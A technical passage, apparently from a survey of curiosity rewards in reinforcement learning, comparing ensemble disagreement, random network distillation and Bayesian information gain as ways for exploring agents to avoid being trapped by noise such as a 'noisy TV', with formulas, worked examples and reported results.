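| 4 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

Disagreement takes four visits to fall below 0.01 in room A and more than a hundred in room B. From the second visit on, the rewards in room A add up to 1/3, while the sum of the coin's rewards, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, though it takes about 12,000 flips to reach 10. The coin's attraction therefore fades slowly, and an agent may spend a long time in room B if all other rewards are small or far away. Part of this attraction is justified, because after four flips the agent doesn't yet know that the coin is fair, and it could find out by flipping more.

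The 1/n result depends on averaging, which means that each new flip moves the prediction less than the last. If the models instead move a constant fraction α of the way towards each outcome, and each sees different flips, their predictions never settle. The disagreement then levels off at

α/(2 − α) × variance of the outcome

which for the coin is 1/3 with half steps and 0.005 with α = 0.01. Room A's disagreement still goes to zero, so the coin eventually becomes the better place to be, and the trap is back in a smaller form.

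This changes if all the models train on the same flips in the same order. Each flip then moves every model towards the same target, so the difference between any two models is multiplied by 1 − α, whatever the coin shows. With half steps, disagreement about the coin falls fourfold per visit, just as in room A, even though the predictions keep changing with each flip. Training on separate samples makes an ensemble diverse but lets noise into the reward, whereas using different starting weights does not let noise in for the simple example. In real networks the noise cancels only partially, because networks with different weights respond differently to the same outcome.

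### The first tests

Pathak and colleagues began with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another image of a 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. This is an easier test than a television because the random images are only outcomes, so the models never have to make predictions from them.

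In the next test, Burda and colleagues' maze, disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better with it. Disagreement also did better in Atari games with "sticky" actions, where the game randomly repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. In *Pong* it started more slowly than prediction error but reached a higher score. A version that needed less computation, which got varied predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single network, did not do as well as the ensemble.

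The last test used a real robot arm that could push or grasp objects on a table. The arm had about 1.6 million possible actions, one for each combination of position, angle and type of movement. The robot learned to touch objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts when trained directly on the gradient of disagreement. With objects it had never seen, 67% of its actions made contact, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a robot trained on prediction error.

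The gap between 67% and 1% is weak evidence about the disagreement reward itself, because the two robots also learned by different methods. The prediction-error robot used REINFORCE, a trial-and-error algorithm whose estimates are very noisy. In a simulation with a single object, Pathak and colleagues kept the disagreement reward and changed only the learning method. The gradient version learned about ten times faster than REINFORCE. *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) repeated the comparison on three simulated tasks. The gradient version again beat the ordinary disagreement reward, although it needed more experience than the paper's new method.

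### Comparing whole distributions and planning ahead

Comparing average predictions misses some disagreements. Suppose one model predicts that a display always shows 0, and another predicts +1 or −1 with equal odds. Both averages are 0, so the variance is zero, although the models disagree completely. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, compare the whole predicted distributions:

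reward = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose one model is certain of 0 and the other predicts +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their average prediction is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0 and 1 bit, or 0.5 on average, so the reward is 1 bit. If both models predict a fair coin, both entropies in the formula are 1 bit and the reward is zero. Shyam and colleagues prove that the reward equals the expected information gain when the models represent the agent's beliefs. For continuous observations, they use a related divergence that is easier to compute and reduce differences in predicted variance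 to a tenth of their size, so the reward in those experiments again depends mainly on differences between the predicted means.

Their method, MAX, also plans. Disagreement can be computed without a real outcome, so the agent can practise in a simulated world where a randomly chosen model supplies each transition and disagreement supplies the reward. It then acts in the real environment, retrains the models and plans again. In a chain of 50 states, where the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped in about half of them, MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two methods that respond to novelty only after the agent encounters it had tried 40% of the transitions after 60 episodes.

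*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of planning to camera images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has one large world model that compresses each image into a short internal state and can predict long sequences of these states. Five small networks also predict the next image's features from the current state and action. The reward is the sample variance of their predictions, and the policy trains entirely on sequences generated by the world model. Plan2Explore can therefore look for places it expects to be novel, whereas an agent that scores only what it has already seen returns to places that used to be novel. It did better than a version that could plan only one step beyond its past experience. After exploring without extrinsic rewards, it could learn many of 20 simulated control tasks using only its world model, almost as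 well as an agent that had received the task rewards throughout.

Sekar and colleagues derive the variance as an approximation to information gain by assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. The assumption matters. For bell-shaped predictions, the expected information gain is

½ log₂(1 + disagreement / noise variance)

A disagreement of 0.25 is therefore worth 2.35 bits where the noise variance is 0.01, but only 0.16 bits where it is 1. The variance reward is the same in both places, so it overrates the noisy one, where each observation provides less information about which model is right.

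MAX and Plan2Explore also count the same uncertainty more than once. Shyam and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states, although the first visit would have settled most of the question. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, remove this double counting with a reward they call Conditional Information Gain. For the second step of an imagined sequence, it is

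reward = log(D₂ + N − C² / (D₁ + N))

D₁ and D₂ are the disagreements at the two steps, and N is an allowance for noise. C measures overlap, which is large when the same models deviate from the average in the same directions at both steps. If D₁ and D₂ are 1 and N is 0.1, the quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 without overlap and 0.19 with complete overlap. For later steps, the formula subtracts what all the earlier steps explain.

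The overlap has to be a single number, summed over all the features. Keeping every feature separate, as the more obvious formula does, treats exploration as finding out which of the five models is right. That yields at most 2.3 bits of information, and one imagined observation can provide all of it, leaving nothing to reward at later steps. When Joseph and colleagues tried that version with a simulated four-legged robot exploring a maze, coverage stopped growing early in training. Removing the subtraction for overlap slowed exploration, while removing the noise allowance had no clear effect of its own. The allowance is one number for the whole environment, estimated from past errors, so it cannot correct the overrating of noisy places.

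CIG had the best overall score of seven rewards across twelve tasks. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 rewards and found that CIG and plain disagreement were among the best on simulated bodies, but not in a survival game.

### Slow escapes, shared errors and noisy inputs

Hou and colleagues object that agents rewarded for uncertainty escape a noisy TV only after wasting many samples. In their noisy version of the MountainCar task, an ensemble's coverage fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. Shyam and colleagues had seen the delay in their own method, MAX. They made the left end of the chain, next to the starting state, a trap where the agent stayed or moved on with equal probability, whatever it did. Models trained on different outcomes of the trap disagreed about it, and this disagreement outweighed the smaller uncertainty at the far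 end. MAX explored more slowly but still tried the other transitions. This fits the 1/n calculation, in which noise delays the agent but does not hold it forever. The calculation also predicts that the delay grows as uncertainty elsewhere shrinks, so the delay should be worst late in exploration.

Shared errors cause the opposite problem, a reward that is too small. If every model in room A started with a prediction of 0, the error would be 4 but the disagreement would be 0, and the agent would have no reason to go there. Different starting weights make this unlikely, but all the networks may still tend to make the same mistake. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five copies of a world model ranked their prediction errors. The correlation was 0.678 in situations like those in the training data, but only 0.027 under random actions, which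 took the models away from that data. The signal was therefore weakest in the unfamiliar situations that an exploring agent is supposed to seek out.

Unlike a curious agent's models, these models did not learn from the new situations during the test. But learning can correct a shared error only if the agent visits situations where the models make it, and rewarding disagreement does not encourage those visits. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* partly remedies this by adding a score for how close a situation is to the training data. The combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

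An error shared by all the models is sometimes useful. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot playing with a bunch of keys, whose positions no practical model will predict. If the models settle on the same rough guess, they stop disagreeing, so the agent is no longer rewarded for playing with the keys and can move on.

The argument that models converge on the average also assumes that they see the same input many times. This is true of the coin, which has only two readings, but static appears in the current observation as well as the next one, so every frame is a new input. Networks with different weights can disagree about new inputs indefinitely, unless they learn to ignore the noisy part of the image.

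The results of Joseph and colleagues only partly support their claim that ensembles are immune to a noisy TV by construction. In three MiniGrid tasks, a useless "drop" action gave the floor or an orb a new random colour. CIG and Plan2Explore kept solving these tasks, while success with five other rewards fell almost to zero. In the maze with the four-legged robot, certain movements recoloured the walls, and Plan2Explore covered less ground than it did without the noise. CIG kept nearly all of its coverage with an ensemble of the same design. Joseph and colleagues do not identify the cause of Plan2Explore's decline. One possibility is that each recoloured view produces a similar disagreement, which CIG counts once per plan and Plan2Explore counts every time.

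### The cost of several models

Five or more world models need more memory and computation than one. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement method's models had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as the single model used for a prediction-error reward. MAX used 32 models for its continuous tasks. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) found that its ensemble-free method clearly beat MAX when the ensembles were small. A small ensemble also gives a rough estimate of the variance. If five models predict a single feature and their predictions are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the variance estimate is about 70% of its average, although averaging over many features reduces this.

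Sekar and colleagues reply that the members don't have to be full world models. Their five small networks share one large model and train in parallel, which adds little to the total computation. Joseph and colleagues, who use the same design, also found that the reward needed negligible computation compared with the underlying agent. The objection is therefore much stronger against ensembles of complete models than against small predictors that share an encoder.

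### Ensembles of value functions

All of these ensembles predict the next observation. In February 2026, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an ensemble that predicts values instead. The value of an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent expects after taking it. Each member i has a fixed random network fᵢ, which assigns an arbitrary value to every state and action, and a second network gᵢ that learns to match it. The method, VBE, trains gᵢ on the made-up reward

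rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γ fᵢ(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and a′ is the next action. When the agent adds up these rewards over time, everything cancels except the first term, so the correct value is fᵢ(s, a) itself. The agent knows this value and can measure the remaining error exactly. It chooses the action with the highest sum of ordinary estimated value and bonus, where the bonus is the largest error |gᵢ − fᵢ| in the ensemble times a constant.

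Wahab and colleagues show that this bonus, unlike the error of a network that copies random outputs directly, reflects the randomness of transitions. The reason is visible in the target towards which gᵢ trains:

target = fᵢ(s, a) + γ [gᵢ(s′, a′) − fᵢ(s′, a′)]

The bracket is the error that remains in the next state. While the possible next states are unfamiliar, a random transition makes the target vary, which keeps the bonus high. Once gᵢ is accurate in all of them, the bracket is zero whichever one occurs, and the target is no longer noisy. A coin flip would therefore stop earning a bonus, because the agent soon knows both resulting states. Television static would keep earning one, because every image is a new state with its own error.

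The experiments with VBE don't include a noisy TV. In a grid world with 1,275 reachable states and no extrinsic reward, VBE was the only one of five methods to visit every state. It also learned fastest in four classic control tasks, two of which have random movements. It beat another ensemble method in all six Atari games but was only roughly level with the remaining competitors. VBE updates one ensemble member per step, so it needs about twice the computation of the basic agent, regardless of the ensemble's size. The bonuses shrank to zero in these experiments, but Wahab and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this while the agent's policy keeps changing.

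## Rewarding unfamiliar observations with random network distillation

Learning progress and ensemble disagreement both start from a prediction of what will happen next, then try to keep the randomness of the outcome out of the reward. Random network distillation (RND) starts from a prediction whose correct answer is never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a neural network random weights, freeze it, and train a second network to copy its output. The frozen network is the target f, and the second network is the predictor f̂. When the agent arrives at an observation s′, its reward is

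reward = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's output is an arbitrary list of numbers, but the same image always produces the same list. The predictor matches this list closely only for images like those it has trained on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar observation. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on many handwritten 0s and a varying number of examples of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new images of that digit.

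In room B, a world model has to predict the coin before it lands, while RND's predictor receives the reading afterwards. The predictor only has to reproduce the target network's output for +1 or −1, and it can learn both exactly.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- The predictor has trained on too few similar examples.
- The correct answer is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or its class of models is too limited.
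- Training fails to find the best predictor in that class.

An exploration reward should respond only to the first cause. RND removes the second because the target is a fixed function of the input, and the third because the predictor can have an architecture able to represent that function, but it does not remove the fourth. Although the target's output is deterministic for a given observation, the observations themselves can still be random.

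The training loop in the Atari experiments works as follows:

1. An agent acting at random takes some steps, which supply initial values for the mean and standard deviation of each pixel.
2. The learning agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game, and the predictor's error on each new observation is the intrinsic reward.
3. The algorithm divides these rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sums.
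4. The policy trains on both kinds of reward, the predictor trains on a random quarter of the new observations, and the cycle repeats.

Before an image reaches either network, the algorithm subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. This normalization matters more than usual because the frozen target can't adjust its weights to the scale of its inputs. Without it, the target's outputs may hardly differ between images, so the predictor would make little error even on unfamiliar ones. The scaling in step 3 keeps the effect of a fixed intrinsic-reward weight more consistent, since prediction errors vary widely between games and over training.

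The agent also estimates future intrinsic and extrinsic rewards separately. The extrinsic estimate counts rewards only until "game over", while the intrinsic estimate includes rewards from later games. Otherwise the agent would treat dying as the end of all novelty and avoid risky moves that might lead somewhere new.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps. Its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The table gives average final scores from 2018. The "prediction error" agent used the same code as RND, except that its predictor received the previous observation and action and predicted the random features of the next observation.

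| Game | RND | Extrinsic reward only | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best earlier score by comparable methods was 3,700. RND's best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and agents that never received the game score still found more than half the rooms.

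The prediction-error agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game's sticky actions made it impossible to predict, near the boundary, whether one more step would take the agent across. This is the same problem as the coin in room B, but it arose in an ordinary game without being deliberately added. The RND agent got little reward at the boundary because both rooms were already familiar.

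Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent rarely experiences them. They also found that RND did not lead the agent to plan far ahead. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the agent rarely happened to do this.

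### How many images the noise has

The predictor improves on an image each time the image appears, so RND's reward shrinks with repeated visits, much like a count-based reward. Traditional count-based methods give a reward of something like 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. Exact counts are useless with images because almost every screen differs from earlier ones in some pixel. RND doesn't need an exact match because the predictor's error also falls on similar screens.

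Suppose the predictor's error starts at 2 for every image, and each appearance of an image halves the error for that image without affecting the others. The reward is the squared error, so one image gives 4, 1, 0.25 and so on, or about 5.33 in total, just as room A did under the prediction-error reward. A display that shows one of M equally likely images on each visit gives 5.33 × M in total, and each visit multiplies its expected reward by 1 − 3/(4M).

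| Display | Distinct images | Visits until expected reward is below 1% of its start | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 1 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Coin | 2 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Television with eight channels | 8 | 47 | 43 |
| 200 random black or white pixels | 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 10⁶¹ | about 9 × 10⁶⁰ |

The reward for watching the coin soon fades, and its total is finite, whereas the disagreement among models that average their coin flips adds up without limit. With 200 random pixels, the agent will never see the same image twice, so the reward is effectively permanent. Whether the reward fades depends on how many images the noise can produce, not on whether an action triggers them.

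The last row is too pessimistic in one respect. The target is a fixed function, so a predictor that learned it would be accurate even on static it had never seen, and the reward would fade long before the agent had seen every possible image. In practice, learning the function can take too long. Bhaskara and Wang tested RND in a grid where half the cells showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels and the other half showed new random pixels at every visit. The agent spent 22.3% of its time in the learnable half early in training, but only 1.3% in the last 5,000 of 35,000 steps.

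That agent's two networks received the pixels. When they received only the row and column of the current cell, the agent spent 52.8% of its late steps in the learnable half. Each cell was now a single input, so its reward faded with repeated visits whatever the display showed. A reward based on visit counts would also be expected to give a nearly even split, because it doesn't distinguish learnable cells from noisy ones. Using position alone therefore keeps the agent out of the trap but gives it no reason to prefer the learnable half.

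Using only position also requires separating it from the rest of the observation, which is easy in a grid and much harder with a camera. It hides anything new in a familiar place, such as a door that has opened, whereas full observations include both the door and the television.

### A reward that fades in places the agent has never visited

The same generalisation that could lower the reward for static can also lower it for new places. Burda and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which the training algorithm is so good that the predictor matches the target on every possible input and all reward disappears. They took the experiment with handwritten digits as evidence that ordinary training doesn't do this. But a milder version does occur. Jeong, Lee and colleagues trained RND on points around a circle in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (November 2026).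 The reward at the centre was about as low as on the circle, although no training point lay nearby.

Their analysis treats the target as a random function and the predictor as a very wide network, which behaves like a fixed rule for combining the outputs it has trained on. For a new input x and visited inputs X, the expected reward is then

reward = k(x, x) − 2A k(X, x) + A K Aᵀ

where k measures how strongly the target's outputs at two inputs vary together, K collects these values for the visited inputs, and A holds the weights with which the predictor combines the old outputs into a guess at x. With one visited input and target outputs of variance 1, the formula becomes

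reward = 1 − 2aρ + a²

Here a is the fraction of the old output that the predictor carries over to the new input, and ρ is the correlation between the target's outputs at the two inputs. If both are 0.9, the reward is only 0.19, even if the new input is a place the agent ought to visit. If a stays at 0.9 but ρ drops to 0.1, the reward rises to 1.63 because the predictor carries over an output that is now wrong. The reward therefore depends on both networks, and a designer can raise it by changing only the target.

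To find out which change would help, Jeong and colleagues split the target's variation over the training data into patterns, ordered by how easily the predictor learns them. The contribution of pattern i to the error that remains is

(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² × (strength of pattern i in the target)

where λᵢ is large for patterns the predictor learns easily and λ is a small constant that limits how closely it fits the data. Easy patterns leave almost no error, however strong they are. Hard patterns leave an error only if the target contains them. In standard RND, the two networks usually share an architecture, so the target mostly contains what the predictor finds easy. Jeong and colleagues identify this as the cause of the premature fading.

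They replace the random network with random waves, called random Fourier features. Output j of the new target is

fⱼ(x) = √2 cos(ωⱼ · x + bⱼ)

with a random frequency vector ωⱼ and a random shift bⱼ. If the frequencies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/α, the outputs at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/(2α²)). The designer can therefore choose the distance at which something counts as new. A small α makes the target vary quickly, so nearby inputs already look unfamiliar, and a large α blurs them together.

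Most of the measured gains come from offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and RND penalises unfamiliar actions instead of providing a reward. The scores are normalised averages over 18 locomotion datasets and six datasets in which a simulated ant crosses a maze. Distributional RND, an earlier variant, uses several random targets.

| Method | Locomotion | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
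| Standard RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Random Fourier target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The new target improves substantially on standard RND in the mazes, but its lead over distributional RND is small, and Jeong and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset. For exploration, they report learning curves over five runs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new target's score kept rising after the other methods' scores had levelled off. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it was the only method to reach 80% success in the time allowed. The choice of α also matters for exploration, since raising it from 1 to 2 increased the time to reach 50% success by 76% across the robot-arm tasks.

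The new target does not solve the noisy TV problem, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, and a small α can make it worse. Suppose an agent sees the same place twice, with independent normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in q pixels. The average correlation between the target's outputs for the two views is

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

For 200 pixels and σ = 0.5, the correlation between two views of the same place is practically zero when α is 1, so every view looks new. With α = 10 it rises to 0.61, but two places that differ by a distance of 1 in everything except the noise then have a correlation of 0.995, and the agent can hardly tell them apart. A single α can't filter out the noise and also preserve small differences that matter. Jeong and colleagues suggest a large α for the noisy parts of the observation and a small one for the rest, which works only if someone can tell which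 parts are noisy.

### A random prior and a learned correction

RND's reward can also be interpreted as epistemic uncertainty about a target that is always zero. Burda and colleagues (2018) pointed out that each output of the two networks resembles one member of an ensemble, which starts as a random function and learns to predict zero. The RND error is the spread that remains across the ensemble. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops this connection for infinitely wide networks.

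The one-input formula above shows how such a connection arises. If the predictor carries over exactly as much as the target's correlation justifies, then a = ρ and the reward is 1 − ρ². This is the Bayesian posterior variance of the target's output at the new input after a noiseless observation of its output at the old one.

But the uncertainty is about the target, not the environment. In room B, the predictor learns the target's outputs after seeing each reading a few times, and the reward vanishes. By then the agent may have seen only ten flips, too few to tell a fair coin from one that shows +1 with probability 0.6. RND stops rewarding the coin quickly partly because it never measures what the agent knows about the coin's odds.

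In September 2026, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, extended the interpretation to long-run behaviour. They write the reward as

reward = ‖g(s) + c(s)‖²

where g is a fixed random function, the prior, and c is a network that learns to cancel it in visited states. What remains after the correction marks novelty at the current state. The agent's value function then adds up the novelty it expects to reach later, with discounting. On this reading, RND is a simple form of optimistic value learning, in which an agent overvalues actions whose consequences it has not yet explored.

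The same study independently found the weakness of random networks. On a curve-fitting task, uncertainty estimates based on random-network priors collapsed in the gaps between clusters of data, but estimates based on random Fourier features did not. Diaz-Bone and colleagues built the Fourier-feature priors into their method, DEVOTE, and compared it with RND and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores only by randomising its actions. RND visited more states than SAC in a grid task called DeepSea and with a simulated running robot, but it failed in a spiral maze. DEVOTE did better than RND in the maze and with the robot.

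The failure in the maze may have little to do with the target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed parts of DEVOTE one at a time and found that the periodic partial reset of the networks' weights mattered most in the maze. The unexplored area keeps moving as the agent advances, and networks that have trained for a long time can lose the ability to adapt to it. The choice of prior mattered less in DeepSea, where almost any random function works as a visit count because each state has its own separate input.

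### Predicting further ahead

RND scores each observation by itself, so it misses novelty in the order of familiar observations. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends in several blue tiles in a row. The agent sees only the tile beneath it. By the time it reaches the end, both colours are familiar, so RND gives no reward for the break in the pattern.

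Their method, RC-GVF, keeps the frozen random network but trains the predictor on a discounted sum of its future outputs:

target = f(oₜ) + γ f(oₜ₊₁) + γ² f(oₜ₊₂) + …

With γ = 0, only the current observation counts and the prediction error is the same as RND's. With γ = 0.6, the value used in most experiments, the sum covers roughly the next 11 steps. The predictor also has a memory of earlier observations, and in the corridor it produces a clear spike of reward at the end.

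Predicting future outputs brings back the problem of irreducible noise, because those outputs depend on random events and on the agent's own partly random actions. If γ is above zero in room B, the target includes coin flips that have not happened yet. RC-GVF therefore trains several predictors, usually two, and multiplies their average squared error by the variance of their predictions. As with ensemble disagreement, the reward for a coin flip disappears once the predictors agree.

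Ramesh and colleagues compared RC-GVF with RND in a "diabolical lock" with 100 columns, noisy observations and ten actions per step. One action leads to the next column and gives a small negative reward, and the other nine lead to a row from which the agent can't return. The only positive reward is at the end. After 20 million frames, RC-GVF had reached column 100 in all ten runs, while RND had reached column 46 on average and 58 at best. Once the agent enters the row it can't leave, its future is easy to predict, so a reward based on predicting the future encourages the agent to stay out.

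The longer horizon only partly explains RC-GVF's success. In a MiniGrid task with locked doors, the version with γ = 0 still did better than RND, and removing either the predictor's memory or the variance term made that version worse. With γ = 0.6, removing the variance term hurt performance more than removing the memory, as one would expect if longer predictions make the error noisier. The best horizon also varied between tasks. A γ of 0.95 worked well in the task with locked doors but poorly in a maze of twelve rooms.

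## Rewarding Bayesian information gain

Random network distillation stops rewarding the coin in room B once both readings look familiar, whether or not the agent has learned the coin's odds. Information gain instead rewards the agent for learning the odds. The agent keeps explicit beliefs about how its environment works, and its reward is the amount by which each observation changes those beliefs. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, another flip doesn't change its beliefs, so the agent earns no reward, however unpredictable the flip was. Elmoznino and colleagues treat this reward as the theoretical ideal and judge more practical curiosity rewards by how closely they approximate it.

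### Measuring a change of belief

Let θ again stand for the unknown facts that govern the environment, and h for everything the agent has seen. Before the next observation, the agent holds a prior p(θ | h), which gives a probability to every candidate θ. Its forecast for the observation s′ is the average of the candidates' forecasts, weighted by the prior (the action is left out to keep the formulas short):

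p(s′ | h) = Σ p(θ | h) × p(s′ | θ)

Once the agent has seen s′, Bayes' rule gives its new beliefs, the posterior:

p(θ | h, s′) = p(θ | h) × p(s′ | θ) / p(s′ | h)

A candidate becomes more probable if it predicted s′ better than the average did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior measures the total change:

information gain = Σ p(θ | h, s′) × log₂ [p(θ | h, s′) / p(θ | h)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals p(s′ | θ) / p(s′ | h). Substituting it splits the gain into two surprisals:

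information gain = −log₂ p(s′ | h) − Σ p(θ | h, s′) × [−log₂ p(s′ | θ)]

information gain = surprisal − surprisal that remains under the new beliefs

Averaging over the possible observations turns the surprisals into entropies and gives the earlier decomposition of expected surprisal, rearranged:

expected information gain = H(s′ | h) − E[H(s′ | θ)]

expected information gain = predictive entropy − expected noise entropy

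This average is the mutual information between s′ and θ. It is symmetric, so the agent learns as much about the rules from the observation as it would have learned about the observation from knowing the rules. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who used it in 1956 to judge how informative an experiment is.

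For a single observation, the divergence can differ from the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one rule over another, and an observation moves it to 50%. Its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but the divergence is 0.74 bits because its beliefs have changed a lot. The two measures have the same average under the agent's own predictions, so an agent that plans by expected gain can use either.

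### The coin and the television

If the agent knows that the coin is fair, the predictive entropy and the noise entropy are both 1 bit, and the gain is 0 bits. Now suppose the agent considers every frequency of +1 between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its forecast for the first flip is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. But biased coins are easier to predict than fair ones, so the noise entropy, averaged over these frequencies, is only 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits. The difference, 0.279 bits, is the expected gain from the first flip.

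The table continues the calculation, averaging over the flips the agent might have seen before. The last column is for a television with 200 black-or-white pixels, each an independent coin with its own unknown frequency.

| Flip or frame | Gain from one coin (bits) | Gain from 200 pixels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |

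The gain from the nth flip is about 0.72/n bits, so it shrinks at the same rate as the disagreement among models that average their flips. The first hundred flips yield a total of about 2.7 bits, and each further bit requires four times as many flips.

Even an exact Bayesian agent will therefore watch an unfamiliar television before leaving it. After about 500 frames, another frame earns less reward than the first flip of a new coin. The agent is learning 200 frequencies it didn't know, so watching is correct by its own standard. The reward is the same for a bit of information about a pixel's odds as for a bit about where a door leads.

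### Agents that seek knowledge

The theory of idealised agents shows how much the exact definition matters. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises extrinsic reward under beliefs about every computable environment. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced this reward with the goal of exploring the world and proved that the new agent explores optimally in the long run for certain planning horizons. But the agent works only in deterministic environments. Orseau said in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

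*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) describes three versions of the knowledge-seeking agent. In the table, p is the probability the agent assigned to what it has observed.

| Agent | Reward | Attracted to known randomness? |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −p | Yes |
| Shannon | −log p | Yes |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Fall in the entropy of its beliefs | No |

In a deterministic environment, every candidate gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1, so the noise entropy is zero, an improbable observation always rules out at least one candidate, and all three agents seek knowledge. When the candidates contain randomness, Square and Shannon can no longer distinguish an unlikely observation from an informative one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore calls the Shannon version entropy-seeking. Viteri and colleagues prove that,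 in a small environment with a hidden alarm, both agents prefer a display of known randomness to useful evidence, regardless of how they discount the future.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the KL version to fix the 2011 agent. The new agent works with any countable set of candidate environments, including the set of all computable stochastic ones. They prove that it does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn little more.

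Such an agent's expected total gain can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, which limits how long noise can keep its attention. With eight equally likely candidates, the agent can expect to gain at most 3 bits in total, from all sources. This limit doesn't apply to the coin with an unknown frequency, because the frequency is a real number and specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits. The total gain from the coin therefore grows without bound, though very slowly.

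### Beliefs about network weights

A neural network has too many weights for exact Bayesian inference. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, a technique called variational inference. Their world model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each weight instead of a single value. The model treats the weights as independent and normally distributed. Training chooses the means and standard deviations to maximise

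average log-probability of the data − divergence of the weight beliefs from the prior

Raising this quantity brings the simplified beliefs closer to the exact posterior. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent acts, receives the next observation and stores the transition in a replay pool.
2. It calculates how its weight beliefs would change if it took one training step on this transition alone, without keeping the change.
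3. It divides the divergence between the trial beliefs and the current ones by a typical recent value (an average of medians from earlier trajectories). It multiplies the result by a constant and adds it to the extrinsic reward.
4. At the end of each round, the network trains on random transitions from the pool, and the policy trains on the combined rewards.

For the trial step, a short formula approximates the divergence. Leaving out a similar term for changes in the standard deviations, it is

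divergence ≈ (λ²/2) × Σ σᵢ² × gᵢ²

where λ is the step size and gᵢ is the slope of the prediction loss with respect to μᵢ. The slope grows with the prediction error, so gᵢ² stays large on coin flips. The reward fades only because σᵢ shrinks as evidence accumulates. For a single weight that estimates the coin's average, σ² is about 1/n after n flips, which reproduces the 1/n decline in the exact calculation. If the σᵢ stopped shrinking, the agent would be back to a weighted prediction-error reward.

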